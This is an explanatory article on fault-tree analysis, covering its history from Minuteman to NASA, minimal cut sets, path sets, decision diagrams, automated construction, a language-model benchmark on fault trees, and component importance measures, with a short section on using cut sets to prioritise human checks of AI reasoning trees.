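# Fault trees, minimal cut sets and which component failures are fatal to a system

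## Fault trees, decomposition trees and the kinds of error

Fault-tree analysis is a method for working out which failures of a system's parts, alone or together, make the whole system fail. Engineers use it on missiles, reactors, aircraft and chemical plants. These systems have many parts, some of which will eventually fail. Engineers need to know which failures matter because they can't guard equally against all of them.

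Adding up the failure probabilities of a system's parts gives a poor estimate of the probability that the system fails. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) gives the example of two amplifiers in parallel, either of which can carry the signal, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing. An analyst who treats every part as vital adds the two chances and gets two in a thousand. If the system fails only when both amplifiers fail, and they fail independently, the chance is one in a million. But while an amplifier that fails "open" leaves the other to carry the signal, one that shorts brings down the system. Vesely and colleagues assume that 90 per cent of failures are open and that all the rest bring down the system, and get a chance of about two in ten thousand. The three estimates use the same parts and failure rates, but differ by up to a factor of 2,000 because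 they make different assumptions about how failures combine.

### The parts of a fault tree

A component is a part that the analyst treats as a unit, and a system is a set of components that together do some job. For example, to get in through a front door, the owner needs a lock that turns and a key that fits it, and a neighbour keeps a spare key. The lock and the two keys are the components. The spare key is redundancy, an extra component that can do the job when another fails.

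A fault tree starts from a top event, the one system failure it analyses, which here is "the owner cannot get into the house". *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), NASA's manual on the subject, gives a practical reason for starting from failure rather than success: people can argue for years about whether an aircraft is a success, but hardly anyone argues about a crash. The top event must still be defined precisely. In one of the handbook's examples, a commuter hopes to reach the office by 8:30 but will put up with 9:00. A twenty-minute delay belongs in a tree for "arrives after 8:30", but on an otherwise smooth morning it would not cause "arrives after 9:00".

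The basic events at the bottom of the tree are component failures that the tree does not break down further, such as "the owner has lost the key". The analyst chooses where to stop. A locksmith, for example, might continue down to the springs of the lock.

Gates connect the levels. At an OR gate, the output failure occurs if any input fails. A torch, for example, goes dark if the bulb or the battery fails. At an AND gate, the output failure occurs only if all inputs fail. *Fault Tree Analysis* (Ericson, 2000) gives the example of a site that loses all power only when the mains, the diesel generator and the battery backup have all failed. In the front-door tree, an AND gate joins the two missing keys, and an OR gate joins that pair to the jammed lock.

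The structure function is the fixed Boolean function that gives, for every combination of failed components, whether the system fails. "Boolean" means that each variable takes only the values 0 and 1. IEEE's *Fault trees* uses 0 for a healthy component and 1 for a failed one. With *l* for the lock, *k* for the owner's key and *s* for the spare, the function for the door is

φ(*l*, *k*, *s*) = *l* OR (*k* AND *s*),

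and φ = 1 means that the owner is locked out. The three components allow eight combinations, and five of them give 1.

A cut set is any set of basic events that together cause the top event. It is minimal if removing any event leaves a set that no longer causes the top event. Of the five failing combinations for the door, three are not minimal because they add one or both missing keys to a jammed lock, which is already enough to keep the owner out. The other two are the minimal cut sets, {lock jams} and {own key lost, spare unavailable}. The order of a minimal cut set is the number of events in it, so these have orders one and two. The jammed lock is a single-point failure because it causes the top event alone.

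The two minimal cut sets contain the same information as the eight-row table. This saves little for three components, but a table for thirty would have more than a billion rows. Systematic methods can compute the minimal cut sets from the gates without writing out the table.

### From Minuteman to NASA

Bell Telephone Laboratories developed fault tree analysis for the US Air Force to study the launch control system of the Minuteman, an intercontinental ballistic missile, out of fear that a nuclear missile might launch by accident. Ericson credits H. Watson and A. Mearns and dates their work to about 1961. Rausand (2005), in *Fault Tree Analysis*, gives 1962. Bell's *Launch Control Safety Study*, which Boeing took as its starting point, is dated 15 September 1962.

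According to Boeing's *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan*, the Air Force wanted analysts to find the probability of an inadvertent or faulty launch, identify the failures that contributed too much to it, and recommend corrections. Each contractor was to analyse the equipment it supplied, and an integrating contractor would combine the analyses. According to Stamatelatos and colleagues, three trees were enough for an overview of the whole weapon: one for an inadvertent programmed launch, one for accidental ignition of a motor and one for a faulty launch.

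According to Ericson, Boeing began applying the method to commercial aircraft in about 1966, and the nuclear power industry took it up in the 1970s. The 1975 Reactor Safety Study, usually called by its report number, WASH-1400, used fault trees heavily and extended the technique. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the handbook by Vesely and colleagues in 1981. The handbook grew out of a course that more than 200 of the commission's staff and contractors had attended since 1975, and it followed a review group's advice that the commission use fault trees more widely.

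NASA was late to adopt fault-tree analysis. According to Stamatelatos and colleagues, the probability of getting astronauts to the Moon and safely back, calculated early in the Apollo programme, was so low that the agency avoided numerical risk analysis until after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Until then it relied on qualitative methods such as failure modes and effects analysis, in which the analyst supposes that a component has failed and works forward to the consequences. A fault tree works backwards from the consequence to its causes. Working forward through failures one at a time is a good way to find single-point failures, but not pairs and triples. An international standard, IEC 61025, now sets out fault-tree analysis. According to IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis*, the safety frameworks for aviation software and nuclear instrumentation are among those that require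 it.

### Decomposition trees

An argument can fail in much the same way as a machine. A decomposition tree splits a question into subquestions and combines their subanswers into a root answer. For example, a tree with three nodes might have the root question "What will the bridge cost?" and the subquestions "How many metres long is the bridge?" and "What does a metre of such a bridge cost?". Multiplying the two subanswers gives the root answer. Either subquestion could be split again, for instance the price per metre into materials and labour, and a large tree may have hundreds of subquestions.

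This decomposition tree shows how answers combine. Converting it to a fault tree, which shows how errors combine, inverts the logic. The cost is reliable only if the length and the price are both right, so an error in either is enough to make it unreliable. The AND condition for success therefore becomes an OR gate for failure. The top event is "the root answer is wrong", and the basic events are wrong subanswers and an error in the multiplication.

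Which errors reach the root matters especially to people who supervise AI systems through decomposition trees. A system can produce hundreds of subanswers, and the person relying on the result may have time to check only a dozen. Often that person could not judge the root answer directly but could judge one small piece of it. If they check pieces at random, they will spend much of their time on subanswers whose errors would not change the root answer.

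*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) recommends something close to this for systems in which several AI agents built on language models work together. The analyst breaks a plausible workflow into tasks, looks for agents whose failure would cascade or hold up everything else, asks which errors would have the worst consequences, and notes every capability that has no backup. Minimal cut sets would make parts of this checklist exact, since a capability has no backup precisely when its failure is a cut set of order one. Analysts can use cut sets before anything has gone wrong, whereas the research described in *DCFA* (2026) starts from a failure and looks for the earliest mistake whose correction could reverse it.

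### Four kinds of error

A fatal error makes the root answer wrong by itself. It forms a minimal cut set of order one, the reasoning equivalent of a single-point failure. In the three-node tree as it stands, a wrong length and a wrong price are each fatal.

A masked failure does no harm unless particular other components fail too. It belongs to one or more minimal cut sets, all of order two or more. Suppose three surveyors measure the bridge separately and the calculation uses whatever length at least two of them report. One wrong measurement doesn't change the result, but two leave no correct majority, so the minimal cut sets for the length are the three possible pairs of surveyors.

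Safety engineers distrust masked failures because they have no visible effect. Boeing's *Fault Tree for Safety*, a guide for aircraft designers, stresses the time it takes to detect and correct a failure in a redundant system, because until then the system is less safe than its design suggests. Boeing's plan for the Minuteman required analysts to count a failure as present for 48 hours if normal maintenance would detect and repair it, and for the whole maintenance period if no monitoring would reveal it. Stamatelatos and colleagues claim that combinations of likely, nearly harmless events are often worse for safety than the rare single disaster. Their foreword gives no numbers, but the claim is plausible because operators don't repair failures they haven't noticed, so masked failures accumulate.

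A recoverable error makes the root answer wrong unless a later check catches and repairs it, so its minimal cut set is {error, missed check}. In the hardware example in Boeing's aircraft guide, a component failure causes the undesired event only if the safety monitor that should detect it has also failed. For the bridge, the check might be a reviewer who compares the price per metre with the prices of recent bridges. A wrong price is then no longer fatal on its own, and {price wrong, reviewer misses it} replaces {price wrong} as a minimal cut set.

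Strictly speaking, a recoverable error is a masked failure whose partner is a check. It deserves its own name because the remedy is different. Improving one check lowers the risk from every error it covers, whereas adding a second surveyor reduces only the risk of a wrong length. An error also counts as "missed" if the reviewer notices it but botches the repair. A check can also add a new fatal error to the tree, as when the reviewer "corrects" a price that was right. Vesely and colleagues give a hardware example in which a system has a one-in-a-million chance per month of being down through hardware failure, and its operators shut it down for five minutes every month to inspect it. The inspections make the system unavailable about a hundred times as much as the failures do.

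The last kind is the inconsequential error, which belongs to no minimal cut set and so cannot affect the root answer. If the AI system also includes a question about when the old ferry stopped running, but the calculation doesn't use the date, a wrong date is inconsequential.

Within one tree, an error can be of only one kind, unless it is both recoverable and masked. If an error is enough on its own to cause the top event, any larger cut set that contains it includes unnecessary events and so is not minimal. An error therefore forms a minimal cut set by itself, appears in minimal cut sets only with other events, or appears in none.

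However, the kind of error depends on the top event. Suppose the length is 1 per cent too high. If "wrong" means any deviation from the true cost, the error is fatal. If "wrong" means more than 10 per cent out, the error is masked rather than inconsequential, because together with a price that is 9.5 per cent too high it makes the estimate wrong, though neither error would do so alone. Rausand warns that fault tree analysis may fail to address some problems because it is binary. This seems an obvious concern for estimates, since a subanswer can be wrong by any amount.

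Errors can also cancel. An overestimated length may offset an underestimated price and leave the cost about right. A tree with only AND and OR gates cannot represent this, because an additional failure in such a tree never makes the system work again. Boeing's guide includes an exclusive OR gate for cases such as uneven thrust on a twin-engined aircraft, which occurs when one engine fails but not when both do. A reasoning tree without such a gate will count some answers as failures even though their errors cancelled. A supervisor should probably prefer this mistake to the opposite one, since nobody would want to rely on errors cancelling.

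These four kinds of error do not measure severity, because cut sets record only what else has to go wrong. An error can therefore be fatal even in a question of no importance. Vesely and colleagues do grade severity, using a scale of negligible, marginal, critical and catastrophic that reflects what a fault does to the system and to the people near it. They class the loss of one of two redundant pumps as marginal.

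All of these definitions assume a fixed tree. That is reasonable for hardware, because engineers can settle the design before they analyse it. Boeing's Minuteman plan uses as its baseline the system as designed, with everything properly connected and operated, and Stamatelatos and colleagues describe a fault tree as a snapshot of one configuration. Vesely and colleagues require a new analysis if the design changes. They treat even a failure as a change of system, so a four-engined aircraft that has lost two engines may be any of six different systems, depending on which two have stopped. A reasoning system, by contrast, may choose its subquestions during the run, based on the subanswers it has already produced.

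## Building a fault tree and finding its minimal cut sets

An analyst can draw the fault tree for a front door without a procedure because it has only three basic events. A tree for a large plant can have hundreds, and an analyst who draws it by intuition will probably leave some out. According to Vesely and colleagues, people regarded fault-tree construction as an art until they realised that the successful trees all followed the same rules. In *An Introduction to Fault Tree Analysis*, however, Andrews and Lunt write that no set of rules guarantees the correct failure logic, and they offer theirs only as a way to make fewer errors.

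### Rules for drawing the tree

The analyst first writes down the top event, stating what goes wrong and when. For example, the analyst would write "motor fails to start when power is applied" rather than "motor off", because a motor on standby should be off. The same rule applies to every event lower in the tree. Vesely and colleagues tell analysts not to fear wordy statements, and to draw a bigger box if the words don't fit. They also warn that the analysis becomes unmanageable if the top event is too general, and gives too narrow a view of the system if it is too specific.

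The analyst next decides where the system ends. Vesely and colleagues give the example of a telephone. If its bell is too quiet to hear from a distant room, the analyst can draw the boundary around the instrument. If there is static on the line, the boundary must include the wires outside the house. The system also needs a boundary in time, since an owner who replaces a car every two years needs a different maintenance policy from one who plans to keep it as long as possible. Money also limits how much the system can include. The state of the ionosphere affects television reception, but someone with a poor picture would do better to study the position of the aerial.

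The analysis also has an inner boundary, the level of detail at which the tree stops. If the analyst wants to calculate the probability of the top event, it makes sense to stop at components for which failure data exist. The analyst may also leave an event undeveloped because it matters little or because nobody has the information to take it further. The diagram marks such an event with a diamond, whereas a basic event has a circle.

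The analyst then works downwards, identifying only the immediate causes at each level, which Vesely and colleagues call the "Think Small" rule. Suppose that a unit D should pass a signal to a unit E, and the top event is "no signal to E". Its immediate cause is "no output from D", which can happen either because D receives no input or because D receives an input but produces no output. An analyst who jumps from "no signal to E" straight to "no input to D" misses the possibility that D itself has broken.

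For each event, the analyst asks whether a component failure could account for it. If so, an OR gate goes beneath the event, and the analyst looks for three kinds of fault:

- A primary fault occurs under conditions that the component should withstand. For example, a pressure tank bursts below its rated pressure because of a bad weld.
- A secondary fault occurs under conditions beyond the component's design, as when the tank bursts above its rated pressure.
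- A command fault occurs when a component works properly but at the wrong time or in the wrong place. For example, an arming device in a warhead closes too soon because a device upstream sent a false signal.

The analyst uses this distinction to decide where to look next. A primary fault usually ends the branch. The other two kinds lead to another part of the system, such as whatever raised the pressure or sent the signal. If no component failure could account for the event, the analyst looks for the smallest set of immediate causes that is necessary and sufficient for it, and chooses a gate to match.

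People often draw OR gates where they need AND gates. The inputs to an OR gate are more specific versions of its output. For example, "valve closed through hardware failure" and "valve closed through human error" are both ways for the valve to be closed. The inputs to an AND gate are different events that jointly cause the output. Vesely and colleagues use this difference as a check and say an AND gate is probably missing if an input to an OR gate looks like a cause of the output rather than a more specific version of it.

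A third common gate, the voting or *k*-out-of-*n* gate, gives an output failure when at least *k* of its *n* inputs fail. The three surveyors who measured the bridge form a 2-out-of-3 gate. These gates are easy to get wrong because designers usually specify how many components must work, not how many must fail. Andrews and Lunt give the example of a system that trips when at least two of its four sensors recognise a condition. It can still trip with two failed sensors, so it fails only when at least three fail. Copying the "2" from the specification into the fault tree would make the system seem more likely to fail than it is. In general, a system that needs *m* of its *n* components to work fails when *n* − *m* + 1 of them fail.

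Two rarer gates are variants of AND. An INHIBIT gate combines an input with a condition. For example, petrol in a line freezes only if the temperature falls below the petrol's freezing point. A priority AND gate requires its input events to occur in a particular order.

The analyst follows three rules to avoid shortcuts. The first is to define all the inputs to a gate before developing any of them. The second is to write an event between every two gates instead of connecting the gates directly. The third, called the "No Miracles" rule, is not to assume that a lucky failure will interrupt a sequence of faults. For example, if fuel is feeding a fire, the analyst may not assume that the fuel valve will happen to jam shut. But if a sprinkler would normally put the fire out, the analyst must include the sprinkler's failure in the tree, joined to the fire by an AND gate.

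### The cooling system

A small cooling system illustrates the whole procedure. Two pumps, P1 and P2, draw water from the same source in parallel, and either can supply enough. Their outputs join and pass through a valve, V, to a reactor. One power supply, S, drives both pumps. Vesely and colleagues use a similar system without the power supply. Adding it makes a considerable difference because its failure alone stops both pumps.

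The top event is "no water reaches the reactor when it needs cooling". The boundary leaves out the pipes, the water source and whatever feeds the power supply. The tree stops at whole components and excludes secondary faults such as a flood in the pump room.

Water fails to arrive if the valve sticks closed or if no water reaches the valve. No water reaches the valve only if both pump branches fail. A branch fails if its pump breaks down or has no power. The tree therefore looks like this:

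- No water reaches the reactor (OR)
  - Valve V sticks closed
  - No water reaches the valve (AND)
    - Branch 1 delivers no water (OR)
      - Pump P1 fails
      - Power supply S fails
    - Branch 2 delivers no water (OR)
      - Pump P2 fails
      - Power supply S fails

Writing "+" for OR and placing terms side by side for AND, the top event is

*T* = V + (P1 + S)(P2 + S).

S appears twice, but it is one event, because there is only one power supply.

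MOCUS, a computer program from 1972, finds the minimal cut sets by starting at the top event and replacing gates with their inputs until only basic events remain. An analyst can do the same on paper with a list of rows. Replacing an OR gate splits its row into several, one for each input, because any one input is enough. Replacing an AND gate puts all its inputs in the same row, because they must all occur. Each pair of braces below is one row.

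| Step | Rows after the step |
|---|---|
| Start with the top event | {no water reaches the reactor} |
| Replace the top OR gate | {V}, {no water reaches the valve} |
| Replace the AND gate | {V}, {branch 1 fails, branch 2 fails} |
| Replace the OR gate of branch 1 | {V}, {P1, branch 2 fails}, {S, branch 2 fails} |
| Replace the OR gate of branch 2 | {V}, {P1, P2}, {P1, S}, {S, P2}, {S, S} |
| Remove repeats within a row | {V}, {P1, P2}, {P1, S}, {S, P2}, {S} |
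| Remove rows that contain another row | {V}, {S}, {P1, P2} |

The last two steps use two laws of Boolean algebra. The idempotent law reduces S AND S to S. The law of absorption removes {P1, S}, because S alone is enough to cause the top event. If every basic event had appeared only once in the tree, the rows would have been minimal without these steps.

The cooling system therefore has three minimal cut sets, {V}, {S} and {P1, P2}. Its four components allow sixteen combinations of working and failed parts, and thirteen of them leave the reactor without water. In each of the thirteen, the failed parts include at least one minimal cut set.

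The power supply, S, is as much a single-point failure as the valve, but this is harder to see in the diagram because S sits beneath an AND gate, while the valve is at the top of the tree. The AND gate protects against the failure of one branch, and losing S fails both. *Fault Tree Analysis* (Ruijters and Stoelinga, 2015), a survey of the field, has a similar example of a computer with two redundant processing units that share one power supply. Its diagram also shows the supply twice, once under each unit.

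The algorithm finds this weakness only if the analyst draws the loss of power as the same basic event under both pumps. If the analyst had instead written "pump 1 has no power" and "pump 2 has no power" as two separate basic events, the same steps would give {V} and four pairs, and the loss of power would no longer appear as a single-point failure. Those cut sets would be right for a system in which each pump has its own supply. That system is safer but has five minimal cut sets instead of three, so the number of cut sets is a poor measure of danger. An analyst can see a shared power supply on a wiring diagram, but two pumps can also fail together from a cause that no diagram shows, such as the same manufacturing defect.

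An analyst can also work from the bottom up. Branch 1 has the minimal cut sets {P1} and {S}, and branch 2 has {P2} and {S}. Combining them gives {S} and {P1, P2} for "no water reaches the valve", and adding the valve completes the list. This method usually takes more work because the intermediate results are larger, but it also gives the minimal cut sets of every intermediate event.

Two engineers will often draw different trees for the same system, which doesn't matter if the logic is the same. Andrews and Lunt show this with a tree that expands to six combinations of the events A, B, C and D. These reduce to two minimal cut sets, {B, D} and {A, B, C}, and a much simpler tree has the same two.

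### Path sets

A minimal path set is a set of components that guarantees water arrives if they all work, but no longer does if any one of them is removed from the set. To find the minimal path sets, the analyst swaps AND and OR gates throughout the tree, replaces each failure with its absence, and applies the same algorithm. For the cooling system this gives V(P1 S + P2 S), where each symbol now means that the component works. The minimal path sets are {V, P1, S} and {V, P2, S}.

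Both contain V and S, because the system cannot work after a single-point failure. More generally, every path set shares at least one component with every cut set. If they shared none, all the components in the path set could work while all those in the cut set had failed, and the system would have to be both working and failed.

A voting gate that fails when *k* of its *N* inputs fail becomes one that needs *N* − *k* + 1 inputs to work. Ruijters and Stoelinga give *N* − *k*, which is one too few. For example, a system of three components that fails when any two fail needs two working components, but their formula gives one.

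A system can have many more path sets than cut sets. *BFL* (Nicoletti, Hahn and Stoelinga, 2022) analyses how a virus might reach a building site. Either an infected worker joins the team and goes undetected, or the team uses an infected object and disinfection fails. This gives two minimal cut sets, each a pair of events. To prevent the top event, at least one event in each pair must not happen. There are two choices for each pair, so there are four minimal path sets. Ten separate pairs would give ten minimal cut sets but 1,024 minimal path sets.

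### When there are too many cut sets

The same multiplication produces many cut sets when an AND gate joins several OR gates. If twenty redundant branches can each fail in two ways, and no two branches share an event, there are 2²⁰ minimal cut sets, or just over a million. A voting gate that fails when any ten of twenty components fail has 184,756. Vesely and colleagues mention a tree with 299 basic events and 324 gates that had more than 64 million cut sets. They add that the number of gates and events is a very poor guide to the number of cut sets, so an analyst may not know in advance whether a computer will finish finding them.

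PREP, an early program released in 1970, could search for cut sets by trying every single failure, then every pair, then every triple. It accepted up to 2,000 components, which form about 1.3 billion triples. ELRAFT, another early program, gave each basic event its own prime number and represented a cut set by the product. For example, if S is 3 and P1 is 5, then {P1, S} is 15. If {S} is also a cut set, {P1, S} is not minimal, because 3 divides 15. On large trees, the products soon became too big for the machine to store.

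The most common remedy was to discard cut sets above a certain order. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 kept only single and double failures when it calculated the effect of independent failures, and examined larger sets only for causes that could make their components fail together. Discarding larger sets is reasonable when small ones account for most of the failure probability, but Vesely and colleagues point out that the analyst can't determine how much probability the discarded sets would have added.

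A binary decision diagram represents the structure function as a series of questions, each about one component, and merges identical parts, which avoids listing the cut sets one by one. For the cooling system, the first question is whether V has failed. If so, the system has failed. If not, the next question is whether S has failed, and if so, the system has failed. If S is working too, the third question is whether P1 has failed, and the fourth, whether P2 has failed, is needed only if P1 has. These four questions replace the table of sixteen combinations. Three paths through the diagram end in system failure, and the failed components along them are {V}, {S} and {P1, P2}.

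The order of the questions affects the size of the diagram. Asking about P1 first, then S, V and P2, produces a diagram with six questions, because the questions about S and V appear once for a working P1 and once for a failed one. On large trees, a bad order can make the diagram too large to be practical. Ruijters and Stoelinga report that even checking whether a given order is the best one is an NP-complete problem, which means that no known algorithm is fast in every case. Converting a fault tree to a decision diagram takes exponential time at worst and linear time at best. In practice, they say, it is usually faster than expanding the Boolean expression, partly because the symmetry of the gates allows many parts to merge. Programs can save more time by finding parts of the tree that share no events with the rest and converting them separately.

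Any method that lists all the cut sets has to write out each one, even if there are millions. Ruijters and Stoelinga therefore reject a published claim that one algorithm finds all minimal cut sets in time proportional to the number of basic events, since the list can be exponentially long.

Often the analyst doesn't need the whole list. Barrère and Hankin (2020), in *MaxSAT Evaluation 2020*, look only for the most probable minimal cut set, which is also an NP-complete problem. They use a MaxSAT solver, a program that takes logical conditions, some compulsory and some with a penalty if broken, and finds the solution with the smallest total penalty. The compulsory condition is that the top event occurs. Each component that fails adds a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of its failure probability. Adding the logarithms of probabilities corresponds to multiplying the probabilities, so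 if the failures are independent, the smallest total penalty belongs to the most probable combination.

Barrère and Hankin demonstrate the method on a fire protection system with seven basic events. Its two sensors fail with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, which become penalties of 1.61 and 2.30. These sum to 3.91, which corresponds to a joint probability of 0.02. The system also has two single-point failures, an empty water supply and blocked nozzles, with higher penalties of 6.91 and 6.21. The most probable cut set is therefore the failure of both sensors, which is ten times as likely as blocked nozzles and would be missed by an analyst who looked only for single-point failures.

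In preliminary results, Barrère and Hankin report that their tool handles trees with thousands of nodes in seconds. It runs several solvers in parallel and takes the first answer, because solvers differ greatly in which problems they solve quickly. The tool did not yet support voting gates. It also returns only one cut set, so an analyst who wants the next-ranked one would have to exclude the first and run the tool again.

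### Automatic construction

These programs all start from a finished tree. Drawing one still takes an expert a long time, and *Fault Tree Construction* (Lim and Gascard, 2025) calls this a significant bottleneck for large systems. The paper surveys attempts to automate the work and divides them into three groups.

Knowledge-based methods start from expert descriptions of components, often tables or graphs that show how a fault in one part affects the next. A program then traces back from the top event to its causes. Researchers have used these methods since the 1970s but have persistently struggled with feedback. A control loop that measures a temperature and adjusts a valve does not fit easily into a diagram in which causes run only upwards. A 1982 algorithm added support for loops but still needed manual pruning and missed some hazards.

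Model-based methods start from a formal design of the system, written in an engineering language such as SysML or AltaRica, and translate it into a fault tree. Engineers can use these methods before the system is built, when changes are cheapest. But someone has to build a model that includes failures as well as normal behaviour, and the tree will be only as complete as that model.

Data-driven methods don't need such a model, because they learn the tree from records of which components had failed and whether the system was working. One approach reverses the usual procedure by first extracting the minimal cut sets from the records, then joining the events in each set with an AND gate and the sets with an OR gate. Another algorithm, LIFT, tests for causal relationships between events, but it is sensitive to noise and its running time grows exponentially with the number of basic events. These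 methods can reveal failure behaviour that the designers didn't know about. But they need records of failures, and the highly reliable systems for which people most want a fault tree are likely to have few.

### Language models and given trees

Language models might help people draw fault trees or use them. *JFTA-Bench* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models use them. The benchmark contains 126 fault trees from 24 fields, including aerospace and power generation, with an average of 140 nodes per tree. The model being tested receives a tree as structured text and talks to a simulated user whose equipment has broken down. At each turn it may ask about one fault or propose one repair. The simulated user, a smaller language model trained for the purpose, gives vague answers and partway through retracts something it said earlier. The tested model passes only if it ends up identifying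 exactly the right faults.

Wang and colleagues tested five models from 2025 on 372 cases. Level 1 cases have one or two underlying faults, level 2 cases have three or four, and level 3 cases have five or more.

| Model | Level 1 (%) | Level 2 (%) | Level 3 (%) | All cases (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.49 | 50.00 | 41.27 | 53.76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.57 | 50.00 | 43.65 | 52.96 |
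| GPT-5 | 56.56 | 50.81 | 43.65 | 50.27 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 55.74 | 37.90 | 30.95 | 41.40 |
| Qwen3-32B | 34.43 | 28.23 | 24.60 | 29.03 |

The top two models differ by only three cases, so the ranking means little, and newer models may well score higher. The kinds of error are more informative. For every model except Qwen3-32B, planning errors were the largest group, at 49 to 60 per cent. Typically, the model asked again about a fault the user had already described, even when its own reasoning suggested it could tell whether the fault was present. Misreadings of the tree's structure made up only 7 to 16 per cent of errors. These models could mostly follow the gates but lost track of conversations of about fifty turns.

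The format of the tree also affected the results. Wang and colleagues compared their nested text, which took about 5,900 tokens (the units of text that a model processes), with a plain list of nodes and connections, which took about 14,700. DeepSeek-V3.2 did worse with the list at every difficulty level, and the gap grew with difficulty.

The benchmark is weaker evidence of whether language models can draw fault trees. Experts wrote the trees for three of the scenarios, and GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 drafted the rest using those trees as examples. Experts then reviewed every draft, so we can't tell from the final trees what the models would produce unsupervised. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that confidentiality kept them from using large numbers of real industrial trees, and that their own trees may lack the noise and complexity of rare malfunctions.

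### Failures nobody thought of

The main criticism of fault trees is that they contain only the failures someone thought to include, whether a person or a program draws them. The algorithms can find every minimal cut set of a tree, but they can't find a cut set that involves an event missing from the tree.

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies system safety, takes the criticism further. She argues that many accidents in complex systems, especially software-controlled ones, result from interactions between components that all met their specifications. If she is right, searching more thoroughly for component failures would not help with these accidents, because no component failed.

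To illustrate her point, suppose the cooling system has a control program that closes valve V when the flow is too high, to protect the pipes. The reactor runs hot, and the operator starts both pumps instead of the usual one. The flow rises above the limit, the program closes the valve, and the reactor gets no water. The valve has not stuck, both pumps are running and the power is on, so none of the tree's four basic events has occurred. The tree's structure function therefore gives 0, the value for a working system.

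Vesely and colleagues concede the first part of the criticism, writing that the faults in a tree "are not exhaustive" and include only those the analyst considers most credible.

They have a better answer to the second part, because they define a fault more broadly than a broken component. In one of their examples, from the American Civil War, General Beauregard sent an officer three messengers, each with a newer version of his orders. All three arrived, but in the wrong order, which harmed the conduct of the battle. No messenger failed, yet Vesely and colleagues count this as a fault that belongs in a tree. The category of command faults covers such cases. An analyst who followed the rules for valve V would have asked what might command it to close at the wrong time. The tree above has no such event because the analyst took a shortcut and went straight to "valve V sticks closed", not because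 the method couldn't include it.

This reply seems right but incomplete. A fault tree can represent the accident once someone has thought of it, and the rules prompt the analyst to look in the right place. But to find the accident, the analyst would still have to know about the flow limit and realise that an operator in an emergency might start both pumps. That knowledge might be split between the programmer and the operator, neither of whom is drawing the tree.

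Engineers can reduce the risk by searching for events with another method before they draw the tree. In a hazard and operability study, which Ruijters and Stoelinga describe as still common in the chemical industry, a team combines guidewords such as "no" or "insufficient" with quantities such as coolant, and asks what each combination would do to each part of the system. A team that considered "too much coolant" at valve V would have had good reason to ask what the control program does when the flow is high. The team would then add the event "program closes V while the reactor needs cooling" to the fault tree beside "valve V sticks closed". If starting both pumps is normal practice in an emergency, the new event is another single-point failure.

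## Ranking components by importance

The minimal cut sets of the cooling system, {V}, {S} and {P1, P2}, show which failures can stop the water but not how likely they are. An engineer who can improve only one component needs to know both. Suppose that when the reactor needs cooling, the valve sticks closed with probability 0.001, the power supply is out with probability 0.002, and each pump is broken with probability 0.05. Suppose also that the four failures are independent, and that the tree is the original one, without the control program that might close the valve.

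### The probability of the top event

Engineers usually calculate such probabilities from failure rates, using formulas from Stamatelatos and colleagues. A component that runs for *t* hours at a constant failure rate λ fails with probability 1 − e^(−λ*t*), which is close to λ*t* when λ*t* is below 0.1. A component on standby may have broken at any time since its last test, so the chance of finding it broken is about ½λ*T*, where *T* is the time between tests. For example, a standby pump with a failure rate of one in 10,000 per hour and 1,000 hours between tests has the probability of 0.05 used here.

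The decision diagram for the cooling system gives the exact probability of the top event. Three paths through it end in failure, and no two of them can happen at once, so their probabilities add:

0.001 + (0.999 × 0.002) + (0.999 × 0.998 × 0.05²) = 0.00549.

A quicker method is to add the probabilities of the minimal cut sets, which gives 0.001 + 0.002 + 0.0025 = 0.0055. This "rare-event approximation" is slightly too high because it counts an occasion twice if two cut sets fail together. Stamatelatos and colleagues say it is accurate to within about 10 per cent when the basic events have probabilities below 0.1, and they advise a more accurate method if the sum exceeds 0.1. Fault-tree software often uses the approximation by default.

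A third method, calculating up the tree one gate at a time, underestimates the probability of system failure by a third, though it looks as reasonable as the other two. Each pump branch fails with probability 1 − (0.95 × 0.998) = 0.0519. Squaring this for the AND gate gives 0.00269, and including the valve gives 0.00369. The error arises because squaring treats the shared power supply as two independent ones, which would both fail with a probability of only 0.000004, whereas the one real supply fails with probability 0.002. The rare-event sum at least overestimates the risk, but this method makes the system look safer than it is. It is reliable only if the branches below each gate have no basic event in common.

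### Four measures of importance

An importance measure ranks components by their effect on the probability of the top event. In the formulas below, *Q* is that probability, *Q*(*i* fails) is its value if component *i* is certain to fail, and *Q*(*i* works) is its value if *i* is certain to work.

Birnbaum importance, named after Z. W. Birnbaum, who proposed it in 1969, answers the question "How much difference does it make whether this component works?":

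*B*(*i*) = *Q*(*i* fails) − *Q*(*i* works).

If the valve sticks, the reactor gets no water, so *Q*(*i* fails) is 1. If the valve works, the probability of system failure is 0.004495. The difference, 0.996, is the valve's Birnbaum importance. It is also the probability that the other components are in a state where the system works if the valve works and fails if it sticks. A pump's importance is only 0.050, because it affects the outcome only when the other pump is broken.

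Fussell-Vesely importance answers the question "When the system fails, how often is this component involved?":

*FV*(*i*) = *P*(at least one minimal cut set containing *i* has failed) / *Q*.

For a pump this is 0.0025 / 0.00549 = 0.46. The four components' scores add up to more than 1 because the two pumps share a cut set, which counts fully toward each pump's score. Some analysts instead define the measure as the fraction by which *Q* would fall if the component never failed, which gives 0.45 for a pump. The two definitions give nearly the same result here because two cut sets rarely fail together.

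Risk achievement worth answers the question "How many times more likely is system failure if this component fails?":

*RAW*(*i*) = *Q*(*i* fails) / *Q*.

Risk reduction worth answers the question "By what factor would the probability of system failure fall if this component never failed?":

*RRW*(*i*) = *Q* / *Q*(*i* works).

| Component | Failure probability | Birnbaum | Fussell-Vesely | Achievement worth | Reduction worth |
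|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valve V | 0.001 | 0.996 | 0.18 | 182 | 1.22 |
| Power supply S | 0.002 | 0.997 | 0.36 | 182 | 1.57 |
| Each pump | 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.46 | 9.6 | 1.83 |

Analysts sometimes express risk achievement worth and risk reduction worth as differences instead of ratios. Stamatelatos and colleagues point out that the two differences then add up to the Birnbaum importance. For example, the certain failure of one pump would add 0.0474 to *Q* and making it perfect would subtract 0.0025, so the pump's Birnbaum importance is about 0.050.

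### Why the ranking reverses

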